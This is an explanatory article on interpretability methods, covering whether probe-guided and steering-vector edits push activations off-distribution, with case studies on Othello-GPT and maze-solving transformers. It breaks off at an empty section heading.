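# Off-distribution activations in probe-guided edits of neural networks

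## Probes, edited activations, and why an edit can mislead

In a probe-guided edit, researchers change a neural network's internal numbers while it processes an input. They choose the change so that a small classifier, the probe, gives a different output for those numbers, and then they observe how the edit affects the network's predictions.

Researchers edit a network's internal numbers to test for world representations, which are internal encodings of the state of whatever produces the sequences the network learns from. For example, a network that learns to continue records of a board game receives only lists of moves, but its internal numbers may also encode where the pieces stand. Suppose researchers edit this encoding so that one piece changes colour, and the network then predicts moves that are legal on the altered board. This is some evidence that the network works out its moves from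 the encoded board, but the edit may also have created a combination of numbers that no game ever produces. The network's response to such a combination may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones.

### Activations and probes

A neural network computes in layers. Its activation at a given layer and input position is the vector of numbers it holds there. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on moves from the board game Othello. Each of its activations has 512 numbers.

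Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind current language models. At each position, it has a vector called the residual stream that every layer reads from and adds to, so later layers can use what earlier layers wrote. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers build up a world representation while several layers read it. The effect of an edit at a single layer may therefore fade, because later layers can still draw on unedited information from earlier positions.

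To find out what an activation encodes, researchers train a probe. They collect many activations, label each with the known state of the world (this square is empty, or black, or white), and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation x. A linear probe has the form

probe(x) = softmax(Wx + b)

where the matrix W and the vector b hold the learned weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Geometrically, a linear probe divides the space of activations with flat boundaries. A nonlinear probe can bend them. The one that Li, Hopkins and colleagues used has two layers, softmax(W₁ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

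An accurate probe shows that an activation contains information about a property, but not that the network uses it. One reason is that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, so high accuracy may reflect computation done by the probe rather than the network (*Excess Separability*, 2026). *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a test of this by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on randomised labels that a probe can only memorise. Nonlinear probes tended to do nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, while linear probes tended to show a wider gap, which is a reason to trust linear probes somewhat more.

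Even a simple probe can succeed on a representation that the network does not use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a hypothetical activation with two parts, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ contains a perfect world representation but the later layers read only Z₂. A probe on the whole activation would still succeed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions that this could plausibly happen when earlier processing leaves behind information that no later computation reads.

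In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on synthetic tasks in which a property of the input varied randomly and was no help with the task. Probes still recovered the property with accuracy well above chance. Belinkov also describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations. They found that removing a property could have little effect on the model's performance even when a probe could read that property easily.

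### Two ways to edit

Hence the interest in edits. If the network uses the encoding, changing the encoding ought to change the behaviour.

The gradient edit reverses the training of the probe. During training the activations stay fixed while the weights of the probe move. For the edit, researchers hold the weights fixed and move the activation:

x′ = x − α ∂L(probe(x), target)/∂x

Here L is the loss, which measures how far the probe's output is from the target state, and α is the step size. The gradient ∂L/∂x points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the update subtracts it to move x in the opposite direction. Researchers usually repeat this step until the probe's output matches the target state.

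The added vector, also known as a steering vector, is simpler:

x′ = x + αv

The direction v is fixed in advance and the same for every input. It might come from the weights of a linear probe, or from subtracting the average activation for white pieces from the average for black ones. The number α sets the size of the edit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, a 2026 paper on correcting such edits, reports that the added vector often needs to be at least as long as the activation.

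With a linear probe, the two edits are nearly the same. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property outputs a probability p = σ(w·x + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the target y is 0 or 1 and the loss is the usual cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the activation x is (p − y)w, so each step of the gradient edit is x′ = x + α(y − p)w. The activation always moves along the probe's weight vector w, and only the distance depends on the input. With a nonlinear probe, the direction also changes between inputs and between steps.

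### What counts as a natural activation

Natural activations are those a network produces on real inputs, without any edit. The phrase has at least three senses, and an edit can be natural in one but not in another.

Strictly speaking, a network's natural activations are the set of vectors that some input produces. If the network takes sequences of limited length from a finite vocabulary, this set is finite, so almost any edit moves an activation outside it, even an edit far too small to matter.

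Weighting each vector by how often it occurs turns the set into a probability distribution. An activation can belong to the set and still be so rare that training barely influenced how later layers respond to it. A string of random words will produce activations like this.

The activation manifold is the thin, usually curved region of activation space near which natural activations lie. It includes the gaps between individual natural activations, so an edited activation can lie on the manifold even if no input produces that exact vector. The manifold is an idealisation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that each layer has one, and that later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold.

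An activation is off-distribution when it lies where natural activations are very rare or do not occur. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test that depends on the goal of the edit. If the edit is meant to turn a white piece black, the edited activation should lie among the activations that real black pieces produce. An edited activation that lies among those for white pieces would be on-distribution but would fail this test.

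In a transformer, researchers often edit only the activation vector at the last position and leave those at earlier positions unchanged. No input may produce the resulting combination of vectors, even if each vector is natural on its own.

### Use, damage and hidden pathways

After a successful edit, the probe decodes the new state and the model's predictions change. Researchers hope this shows that the model uses the representation, meaning that the edit changed behaviour through the computation that normally takes the representation as input.

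The edit might instead change behaviour by damaging the computation in general. In language models, adding a strong vector to the activations does this visibly. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes text becoming less fluent and more repetitive as the activation drifts away from natural ones. Damage can also be subtler. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, a 2024 survey, warns that the more powerful an edit is, the more it may disturb besides its target, until nobody can tell whether the change in behaviour came from the target or from the other disturbances.

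*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats worse performance on a task after researchers reduce the relevant information as evidence that the model uses that information. This evidence is weak without a control, because damage from the edit would also make the model do worse. Damage is a less likely explanation when the model improves. Belinkov describes an early example in which Giulianelli and colleagues used gradients to shift a language model's activations towards the correct grammatical number of a verb's subject. The model got better at examples that test subject-verb agreement, and its predictions on general text hardly changed.

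An edit can also activate a hidden pathway, which is Grant and colleagues' term for a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations and affects behaviour only after an edit. This can be hard to notice, because the network may produce exactly the behaviour that the researchers predicted through a mechanism it never uses on real inputs.

### An example in two dimensions

The smallest example of this has activations with only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The two are equal on every real input, so the natural activations form a line segment of points (t, t), with t running from −1 to 1. Suppose t is positive when a certain square holds a black piece and negative when it holds a white one.

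A probe that checks whether x₁ is positive is always right, and so are one that checks x₂ and one that checks the sum x₁ + x₂. No amount of natural data will separate the three by accuracy.

Editing the activation (−1, −1), which represents a white piece, to (1, −1) flips the probe on x₁ to black but leaves the probe on x₂ at white. The sum is now 0, on the boundary between black and white. The nearest point of the segment is (0, 0), so the edited activation is at least √2 ≈ 1.41 away from any natural activation.

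The effect of an edit depends on what the later layers compute. The table gives the output of several possible later computations for the original activation, the edit to (1, −1), and an edit to (1, 1).

| Later computation | (−1, −1), original | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ + 4·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1.5) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
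| x₂·max(0, 1 − \|x₁ − x₂\|) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The edit changes the output of a layer that reads x₁ from −1 to 1, which counts as use. A layer that reads x₂ gives the same output as before. For that layer, the edit lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of changes to an activation that leave the later output the same for every activation considered.

The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1.5) is a hidden pathway. On real inputs x₁ − x₂ is always 0, so the unit outputs ReLU(−1.5) = 0. After the edit x₁ − x₂ is 2, and the unit outputs 0.5. Suppose the network adds four times this unit's output to x₂, as in the fourth row. On real inputs that network reads only x₂. After the edit its output goes from −1 to 1, the same as for a network that reads x₁, so an experimenter who saw only the outputs would conclude that it reads x₁.

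The last row shows damage. Its computation also equals x₂ on every real input, but it outputs 0 when the two coordinates differ by 1 or more. The edit therefore removes the white reading without producing a black one. Editing the other coordinate instead, to (−1, 1), also gives 0, so a control edit of equal size would expose the damage. A test that only checked whether the prediction had changed would have counted the first edit as a success.

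### Why a gradient edit resembles an adversarial example

The probe determines which of these edits a gradient edit produces. With the probe on x₁, the gradient points along the first axis, towards (1, −1). With the probe on the sum, it points along the line of natural activations, towards (1, 1). Only the second edit is natural, although the two probes are equally accurate.

Training does not reliably pick the better probe. In the example, every activation is a multiple of (1, 1), and each training step changes a linear probe's weights by a multiple of the activation (ignoring any penalty on large weights). If the weights start at random values, training therefore leaves their component along (1, −1) unchanged. This component does not reduce the probe's accuracy, because no real activation has a component in that direction, but a gradient edit still moves the activation along it.

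An adversarial example is an input, typically an image, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier answer wrongly. Attackers find the alteration by following the classifier's gradient, which leads to whatever changes the classifier's output, whether or not real images vary that way. The gradient edit likewise follows the probe's gradient, so it can change an activation in ways that real activations don't vary.

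Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, edit activations with two standard adversarial attack algorithms. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that moves each coordinate by a fixed amount ε. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the activation back whenever a coordinate has moved further than ε. The limit is meant to contain the damage, and they used 0.1 for their main results partly because even random changes did considerable harm at 0.3. However, limiting the size of an edit does not keep it near natural activations, because even a short step can leave a thin manifold.

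Tucker, Qian and Levy, who edit sentence representations by gradient in *What if This Modified That?* (2021), acknowledge that their method resembles adversarial attacks but say its goal is different. An attack on an image pushes the classifier to a wrong answer, whereas their edits move a representation from one valid reading of an ambiguous sentence to another. This is a fair defence of the goal, but it does little to justify the method, because a probe can assign the intended reading to an activation that the network never uses to encode that reading.

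### Naturalness against causal resolution

Allowing only natural edits avoids this problem. In the example, that means editing (−1, −1) to (1, 1), an activation that a real black piece produces, so the silent unit stays silent and nothing breaks. But as the last column of the table shows, every computation except the silent unit on its own now outputs 1, so the experiment cannot show which coordinate the network reads. We could have learned just as much by giving the network a different input that produces (1, 1).

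This is the trade-off between naturalness and causal resolution, which is an edit's ability to distinguish the possible causes of a behaviour. If two quantities always move together on real inputs, an edit can distinguish them only by moving one without the other, which takes the activation away from the natural ones. In the example, a layer that reads x₁ and a layer that reads x₂ differ in output by |x₁ − x₂|, and the activation's distance from the line x₁ = x₂ is |x₁ − x₂|/√2, so resolution is exactly proportional to distance.

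*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) proposes studying grammatical properties by changing the input instead of editing the activations. Every activation is then one that the network really produces. The trade-off is that x₁ and x₂ change together, so the experiment can establish that grammatical number affects the network's behaviour but not which of the two causes the effect.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg argue instead that it makes sense to test a world representation outside the set of activations that inputs produce, in order to establish that it plays a causal role. Grant and colleagues regard any departure from that set that later layers can detect as potentially harmful. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. If the claim is only that the network's behaviour depends on the colour of the piece, it can be tested with edits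 that stay on the line of natural activations. But the claim that the network reads the colour from x₁ is about what would happen if x₁ changed alone, which no natural activation can show.

The experimenter can partly choose how far an edit moves the activations off the line. Starting from (−0.2, −0.2), an edit to (0.2, −0.2) also flips the probe on x₁, and it ends only 0.28 from the line. The output of a layer that reads x₁ changes sign. The output of the network with the hidden pathway stays at −0.2, because x₁ − x₂ is now 0.4 and the silent unit responds only above 1.5. The smaller edit therefore distinguishes the two networks, which the larger edit failed to do. It would not distinguish them if the silent unit's threshold were 0.1, and an experimenter who does not already know the network's hidden units cannot tell how small the edit needs to be.

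## Othello-GPT: editing the board by gradient and by added vector

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, so a list of moves does not directly show the colour of each disc. A short program can work out the board from the list, and also which moves would be legal if one disc had the other colour. Researchers who edit a network's encoding of the board therefore know exactly what the network should predict afterwards.

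### The network and its probes

Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT with eight layers and a vocabulary of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. They trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. They trained another copy without any games that begin with one particular move of the four possible first moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorisation does not explain the main version's low error rate.

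Their probes classify each square as empty, black or white. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes did better, but their error never fell below 20%. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reached an error as low as 1.7% on the activations after layer 7. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time, hardly better than the linear ones. The probe's hidden layer therefore cannot reconstruct the board by itself from the information about the moves in an untrained network's activations.

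For each edit, the researchers chose a square and a new state for it, then adjusted the activation along the nonlinear probe's gradient until the probe output the new state. They changed only the activation at the last position, from which the network predicts the next move. They edited this activation at a chosen layer, let the next layer compute its output from the edited activation, edited that output too, and repeated this through the final layer. Starting at layer 4 worked best, which meant five edits per prediction. Earlier studies had used gradient edits through probes to study grammar in language models, but a sentence has no complete list of correct continuations to score the result against.

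### How an error is counted

Li and colleagues compare the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves. They add the number of illegal moves on the network's list (false positives) to the number of legal moves missing from it (false negatives). Because both lists have N entries, every illegal move on the network's list displaces exactly one legal move, so each mistake counts twice.

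Suppose four moves are legal before an edit, and the edit adds a fifth. A network that does not respond to the edit will still rank the original four first, and an illegal square will probably come fifth. That square is a false positive and the missed legal move is a false negative, so the error is 2.

The baseline is the error in the unedited network's predictions, measured the same way against the altered board. It averaged 2.68 on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 2.59 on 1,000 that it cannot. After the edits, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06. Any board with a mistake adds at least 2 to the total, so the edited network made mistakes on at most about 60 of the reachable boards and 30 of the unreachable ones.

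The score depends only on how the network ranks the moves. A newly legal move counts as correct once it ranks above every illegal move, even if it is far less probable than the other legal moves. Li and colleagues also compared the network's predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution over the legal moves, and found a similar trend across starting layers.

### What the low errors rule out

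General damage to the network would produce a much higher error. If an edit completely scrambled the ranking of the 60 squares and eight moves were legal, only about one of the network's top eight would be legal. The error would be about 14, much worse than if the network had not responded to the edit at all. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, a report on a similar network, describes an added vector so strong that all moves ended up with similar probability, legal or not. An average error of 0.12 requires the network to keep the legal moves that the edit should not affect, drop those that have become illegal and add the new ones. The edit could still do mild damage that lowers some probabilities without changing the ranking.

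The effects of the edits also follow the rules of the game closely, which would be unlikely if they came from damage to the network. Li and colleagues took a predicted move, edited each square in turn, and recorded how far the probability of the move fell. The squares that mattered were almost always those that make the move legal. When a move traps discs along two lines, editing one line does not remove the prediction, because the other line keeps the move legal.

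We can probably dismiss a dormant circuit that computes legal moves on its own, since a circuit that is silent in every real game is unlikely to have learned the rules of Othello during training. A hidden pathway is harder to exclude because it could work without encoding the rules. It would only have to pass the edit into the encoding that later layers normally read, and those layers would then compute legal moves as usual. The two-dimensional example had such a pathway, a silent unit whose output the network added to x₂.

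The results are strong evidence that some part of the network computes moves from an encoding of the board, because the predictions fit the altered board so well. They are weaker evidence that this encoding is the one the nonlinear probe detects at layer 4.

### Unreachable boards and unnatural activations

Li and colleagues call their two sets of boards "natural" and "unnatural". They regard the unnatural boards, which are unreachable, as a stringent test because they are far from anything in the training data. The worry about probe-guided edits, however, is about off-distribution activations, not off-distribution boards. A gradient edit can produce an activation that no game produces, even when the probe decodes an ordinary board from it.

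If the altered board is reachable, we can compare the edited activation with natural ones by running the network on other move sequences that lead to that board. These sequences have the same length as the original, because every move adds one disc and changing a disc's colour leaves the total the same. The comparison would need many sequences, since games with different histories can end in the same board but produce different activations. If the edit stays on-distribution, the edited activation should lie among the activations from these games.

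No legal sequence of moves produces an unreachable board, so there is no natural activation of that board to compare with the edited one. Weaker comparisons could still measure how far the edited activation lies from natural activations in general, or how closely the representation of the edited square matches that of the same square in games where it holds a black disc. Li and colleagues report no distance from natural activations for either set of boards.

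The unreachable boards test whether the network can apply the rules to arrangements of discs that it has never encountered. It can, which suggests that later layers combine information about separate squares instead of recognising whole positions. The average error was lower on these boards than on the reachable ones, but the difference comes from at most a few dozen boards, and the two sets may also differ in how many moves are legal or how many discs each move traps. Neither the average error of 0.06 nor the label "unnatural" for these boards shows whether the edited activations were natural.

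### Why the edit has to be repeated

In an appendix, Li and colleagues describe a single edit across layers. They changed the colour of the disc on square C4 in the activation after layer 5, but when they probed the output of layer 6, the disc had its original colour again. They repeated the edit there and in later layers, and eventually the new colour persisted without further correction.

They interpret this as the network correcting false information, using what attention copies from the unedited earlier positions. On this view, layer 6 updates the board from the record of moves, as it would in any game.

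A less favourable explanation is that the edit at layer 5 may have moved the activation mainly in a direction to which only the layer-5 probe responds. Each layer has its own probe, and the gradient edit is designed to change the output of only one of them. The layer-6 probe would then output the original colour even if layer 6 had not reversed the edit, and the edit would resemble an adversarial example against a single probe. The new colour persists in later layers, which counts against this as the whole explanation, because edits that affect only one probe would never carry over to the next. Applying the layer-5 probe to the output of layer 6 would help separate the two explanations.

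Either way, we can infer less from the final result when the edit is repeated. If the prediction is correct after five edits, we can't tell which of them was responsible, and each edit is another chance to activate something that is inactive in real games. The edits also make the last position encode one board while the earlier positions encode another, a combination that no game produces.

The final edit changes the output of layer 8, which the network converts directly into scores for the 60 moves, so it might affect a move's score without any computation on the board. But Li and colleagues found that editing only the deepest layers changed the probe's output and left the predictions largely unchanged. They explain that too little computation remains to adjust the predictions to the new board. The middle-layer edits must therefore cause much of the change in predictions, as we would expect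 if later layers use the board state represented there.

An edit might also change squares that the researchers meant to leave alone. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this with an extra term in the loss:

loss = (loss on the square to change) + β × (loss on the other squares)

A larger β penalises unwanted changes more heavily. With edits starting from layer 5, the average error on reachable boards was 0.22 without the penalty. For nine values of β between 0.1 and 0.9, the error ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with no clear pattern, and only β = 0.3 gave a lower error than no penalty.

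If the remaining errors came mainly from unwanted changes to other squares, the penalty should have helped, but it did not. This is little evidence about whether the edited activations are natural, because the penalty constrains only the probe's output. Many different activations produce the same output for all 64 squares, and nothing in this loss favours the ones that occur in real games.

### From gradient descent to a fixed direction

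Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, was sceptical of the method for much the same reason, since a technique as powerful as gradient descent can easily take a network far from how it originally functions. Nanda still considered the edits strong evidence that the probe had found something real, because the network produced legal moves for the edited board. But if the network really represented the board, a simpler edit should work too.

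The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network encodes them as "mine" or "yours". Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. The direction that represents a black disc when black is to move represents a white disc one turn later, so a linear probe for black and white cannot use it consistently. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports 99.6% accuracy for linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75% for linear probes for black and white.

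Nanda's first edit changed a single coordinate at a single layer. Let v be a vector of length 1 in the mine-versus-yours direction for one square. The activation's coordinate along v is x·v, and the edit reverses its sign and multiplies it by a scale s:

x′ = x − (1 + s)(x·v)v

Setting s = 1 reflects the activation, so its length stays the same and its coordinate changes sign but not size. If "mine" and "yours" are roughly symmetric in real games, the new coordinate has a size typical of those games. With s = 16, the largest value Nanda tried, the coordinate becomes sixteen times as large as it was before the edit. The first attempt used s = 1 after layer 4 and worked fairly well. Later attempts required adjusting the scale somewhat, and in one game the edit worked only when applied after layer 3.

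These were case studies, which Nanda describes as the weakest part of the work. Newly legal moves also tended to stay less probable than moves that had been legal all along. In the games Nanda edited, legal moves had log probabilities of about −2 and illegal ones about −11. Nanda points out that even a rise from −11 to −4 is a large effect. It makes a move about 1,100 times as probable, but still only about one-seventh as probable as a typical legal move. Li and colleagues' score would count such a move as correct.

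Nanda suggests several reasons for the shortfall, including redundancy in the network. It was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some activations and so encourages the network to store the same information in more than one place. An edit along a single direction may therefore leave other copies unchanged. The edited activation would then contain conflicting information about the square, which natural activations would rarely do.

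Nanda and colleagues tested added vectors on 1,000 cases, scored the same way. They added the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", scaled by α, at every layer. They also tried a new edit, erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction. The table gives the average errors.

| Edit | Changing a disc's colour | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.723 | 2.73 |
| Gradient edit through a nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
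| Added vector from a linear probe | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Adding a vector is at least as effective as gradient descent, even though it leaves far less room for accidental success. The direction of a gradient edit through a nonlinear probe varies, so the edit could succeed by exploiting a different weakness each time. The same added vector for a given square has to work across many games, so its success can't depend on a search tailored to each activation.

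Editing along a fixed direction can still move an activation away from natural ones or into a hidden pathway, as the edit to (1, −1) did in the two-dimensional example. The size of the edit also matters. The residual stream carries each added vector forward, and Nanda and colleagues found that the probe directions are similar from layer to layer. If no layer counteracted the additions, adding equally long vectors at all eight layers would therefore move the activation nearly eight times as far as adding one.

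Nanda and colleagues also found a direction that encodes whether a disc changed colour on the latest move. A disc that has just changed colour always belongs to the player who has just moved. If an edit gives that disc to the other player but leaves the "flipped" direction unchanged, the activation represents a combination that never occurs in a game of Othello.

Subtracting the "flipped" direction while leaving the colour direction unchanged reduced the average error from 1.686 to 0.486. The predictions moved most of the way towards those for a board on which the disc had not flipped. The network therefore has at least two related encodings that can change its moves, and editing one does not automatically update the other to match.

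### Which layers respond to an edit

Both Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues edited several layers to get their main results. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only if they edited enough layers. Later layers can still use information that was not edited, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may also compensate for the edit, as McGrath and colleagues had observed in language models. Edits at a single layer are easier to interpret, because everything after the edit is the network's own computation.

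Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time. They took a partial game and two possible next moves, which lead to different boards. They ran the network on the game with the second move, replaced the activation at one layer with one that their linear probe decodes as the board after the first move, and compared the resulting move scores with those the network produces when the first move is actually played. Averaged over 50 games, the two sets of scores were closest when the edit was made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there.

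This design avoids one problem with Li and colleagues' edits. The two games differ only in their last move, so every earlier position has the same activations in both, and the edited position does not conflict with the rest of the game. A real activation for the target board is also available at every layer, and copying it in would reproduce the real scores exactly. Hazineh and colleagues compare the scores, but they could also use this setup to measure the distance between their constructed activation and the real one directly.

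Edits in the last layers probably fail because they come too late for the network to work out the new legal moves. After layer 8, the network computes its scores with a single linear operation, but whether a move is legal is not a linear function of the board, because it depends on particular combinations of discs. The failure is also a useful control, since it shows that an edit can change the board a probe reports without changing the network's predictions.

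Hazineh and colleagues also trained a network with only one layer, and it predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could find the board in its activations, but editing the board there did not have the expected effect. They conclude that this network encodes the board without using it. However, if the edit comes after the single layer, no computation remains that could turn a new board into new moves. The layer could still use information about the board internally without this experiment detecting it. Their network with four layers and one attention head responded to edits much like the full-sized one.

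Baldwin also edited single layers, in a retrained network whose predictions were legal in 99.8% of positions. In one example, adding vectors for two discs after layer 4 removed all the newly illegal moves from the predictions and gave the newly legal moves the same probability as the other legal moves. Placing a disc on an empty square also worked almost perfectly with vectors at a single layer. This is a more extreme change than flipping a disc. In real games, a square outside the centre is empty exactly when no player has moved there, so the edited activation represents a disc that the list of moves rules out.

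In another of Baldwin's examples, an edit changed more of the board than intended. Baldwin changed the colour of the disc on A1, which should not have affected the legal moves, but the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal on the intended board. The probe showed that the disc on neighbouring B2 had also changed colour, because the directions for the two squares overlap. The network's prediction was correct for the board that the activation now encoded, so someone who looked only at the moves would have wrongly concluded that the network had failed to use its board representation.

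### Replacing the whole activation

Baldwin then replaced the entire activation at one layer. A linear probe turns an activation of 512 numbers into 192 scores, three for each square. Many activations give the same scores, because an activation can vary in at least 320 independent directions without changing them. Baldwin used the pseudo-inverse, a standard method that gives the shortest activation with the desired scores. It sets the activation's components in those directions to zero, which deletes any information that the probe does not use.

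Natural activations are unlikely to look like this, because the network also has to track things other than the board. Nanda and colleagues had already found that it encodes which discs have just flipped. When Baldwin replaced the activation in the middle layers, the network's predictions closely matched the new board, although Baldwin had expected the replacement to make the network incoherent. Across about 28,000 tests, the network put the least probability on illegal moves when the activation was replaced after layers 4 and 5. If Baldwin replaced it too early, the board mostly reverted to that of the real game. Replacing it too late removed information that the network needed to work out the moves.

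This result shows that a highly artificial activation can still produce sensible moves, so low error scores are not evidence that an edited activation is natural. Much of what the replacement deletes seems to make little difference to which moves the network predicts, at least from layers 4 and 5 onwards. If so, many departures from natural activations lie in or near the behavioural null-space and are harmless. However, some departures outside it may cause the effects that the researchers attribute to the board.

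### Directions from a different game

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested how precise the direction of an added vector must be. They trained networks on mixtures of games with the same board but different rules. In one variant, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. They trained separate linear probes on each game, then edited boards in one game using directions from the other game's probe.

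The borrowed directions worked nearly as well as the matching ones, and Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network uses a shared encoding of the board for both games. However, the probe directions for standard Othello and DelFlank had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. At this similarity, which corresponds to an angle of 48 degrees, a borrowed vector of length 1 has a component of 0.67 along the matching direction and a larger one of 0.74 at right angles to it.

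A shared encoding may well be part of the explanation, but so may the strength of the edit. The researchers added vectors at all eight layers with a scale of 5, and they warn in a footnote that editing every layer "may over-intervene" and that they had not fully optimised the scale. If the network reads only the matching direction, a borrowed vector would need to be about 1.5 times as long to have the same effect. This difference would not appear in the results if both vectors were already much longer than necessary. Repeating the comparison with weaker edits at a single layer would show whether the network treats the two directions as interchangeable.

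Another experiment in the same paper has a control that would be useful for board edits. Some sequences of moves are legal under two sets of rules, and Chawla and colleagues identified a small circuit that influences which rules the network applies to them. They took the total probability the network gave to moves legal in exactly one of the two games, and measured the share that went to moves legal only in standard Othello. Adding vectors to the circuit raised this share from 0.48 to 0.68 in one direction and lowered it to 0.01 in the other. As a control, they steered the next most important attention head in the same layer along its own learned direction, and the share did not change, so general disturbance is an unlikely explanation for the circuit's effect. A comparable control for board edits would add a vector of the same length that should not affect the board.

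### Whether the unedited network needs the board

Even an edit that produced perfectly natural activations would not show how often the network relies on the board in ordinary play. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which their probes first recover the whole board with the layer at which the correct legal moves first appear. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared before the whole board could be recovered, and more often towards the end. The pattern persisted when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal.

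The paper suggests that the network may have simpler ways to predict moves late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the board still worked at that stage, reducing the average error from 1.988 to 0.112 in 1,000 positions after move 30. One possible explanation in the paper is that the network contains several circuits for predicting moves, of which the board circuit is only one. Another is that the network makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to refine it in later layers.

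If the network has several circuits, a successful edit shows that changing the encoded board can override the circuits that don't use it, but not that the original prediction depended on the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for this in their definition of a world model. They describe Othello-GPT as having one while also using a variety of brittle heuristics, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour. The edits establish that Othello-GPT can compute legal moves from an encoded board, including boards it has never encountered, but not how much of its ordinary play works that way. In the endgame, that share may be smaller than the edits suggest.

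## Maze-solving transformers: adding a corridor and removing one

Most edits to Othello-GPT changed a disc from one colour to the other. In a maze, two neighbouring cells are either connected or not, so researchers can compare adding a connection to the encoded maze with removing one. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for transformers that find paths through small mazes. Adding a connection worked better than removing one. One network could use a connection added to its activations, although it failed when the input text listed the extra connection.

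### The mazes and the networks

The input describes a maze as a list of connections in random order. Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, a neighbouring cell and a semicolon. The input then names the start and target cells and ends with a marker that opens the path. The network writes the path one cell at a time, always choosing the most probable token, until it produces an end marker. The mazes have no loops, so only one path is correct.

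Spies and colleagues trained their networks on 5 × 5 mazes in which every cell is reachable and on 6 × 6 mazes with sparser connections. They studied the best network for each of two ways of encoding token positions. One, called Stan, learns a separate vector for every position in the input and solved 96.6% of mazes. The other, Terry, uses rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart two tokens are, and solved 94.3%. Both have six layers and activations of 512 numbers.

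The difference matters for inputs longer than any in training, because Stan's vectors for the extra positions are untrained. When Spies and colleagues tested networks on such inputs, only some with rotary embeddings could solve the mazes at all.

In both networks, attention heads in the first layer combine information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows them. After this layer, the activation at each semicolon encodes the preceding connection, so the semicolons are an obvious place to edit.

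### A feature for each connection

*Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that such networks represent the maze linearly. But edits based on linear probes had limited success in changing the path, so Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a larger set of numbers, called features, using only a few at a time. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and researchers hope each will correspond to one meaningful property.

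They trained one autoencoder with 2,048 features for each network, on the residual stream after the first layer. To find the features for a given connection, they trained decision trees to predict from the features at a semicolon whether the connection was present. This step still uses labels, but only to choose among directions the autoencoder has already learned.

Unlike the probes in the two-dimensional example, an autoencoder must reconstruct the activations, so a feature with a component that natural activations lack would normally make the reconstruction worse. This makes edits less likely to move activations off-distribution, but it can still happen if two features are always active together. Their unnatural components can cancel, and editing only one feature then reintroduces its unnatural component.

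Terry has one feature for each connection, while Stan uses both a feature specific to the connection and a general one that appears at every connection's semicolon. Spies and colleagues suggest that probe edits failed in networks like Stan because a single probe direction also disturbs the general feature.

Editing only Stan's specific feature may cause a milder form of the same problem. When Spies and colleagues compared the features with what the first-layer heads write, they got the best match by subtracting 0.6 times the general feature from the specific one, so switching on the specific feature alone does not quite reproduce what the heads do. With the subtraction, the match was excellent, which is good evidence that the network normally uses the feature to process mazes and that it is not a dormant direction. The pattern in Terry was less clear.

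### Switching a connection on or off

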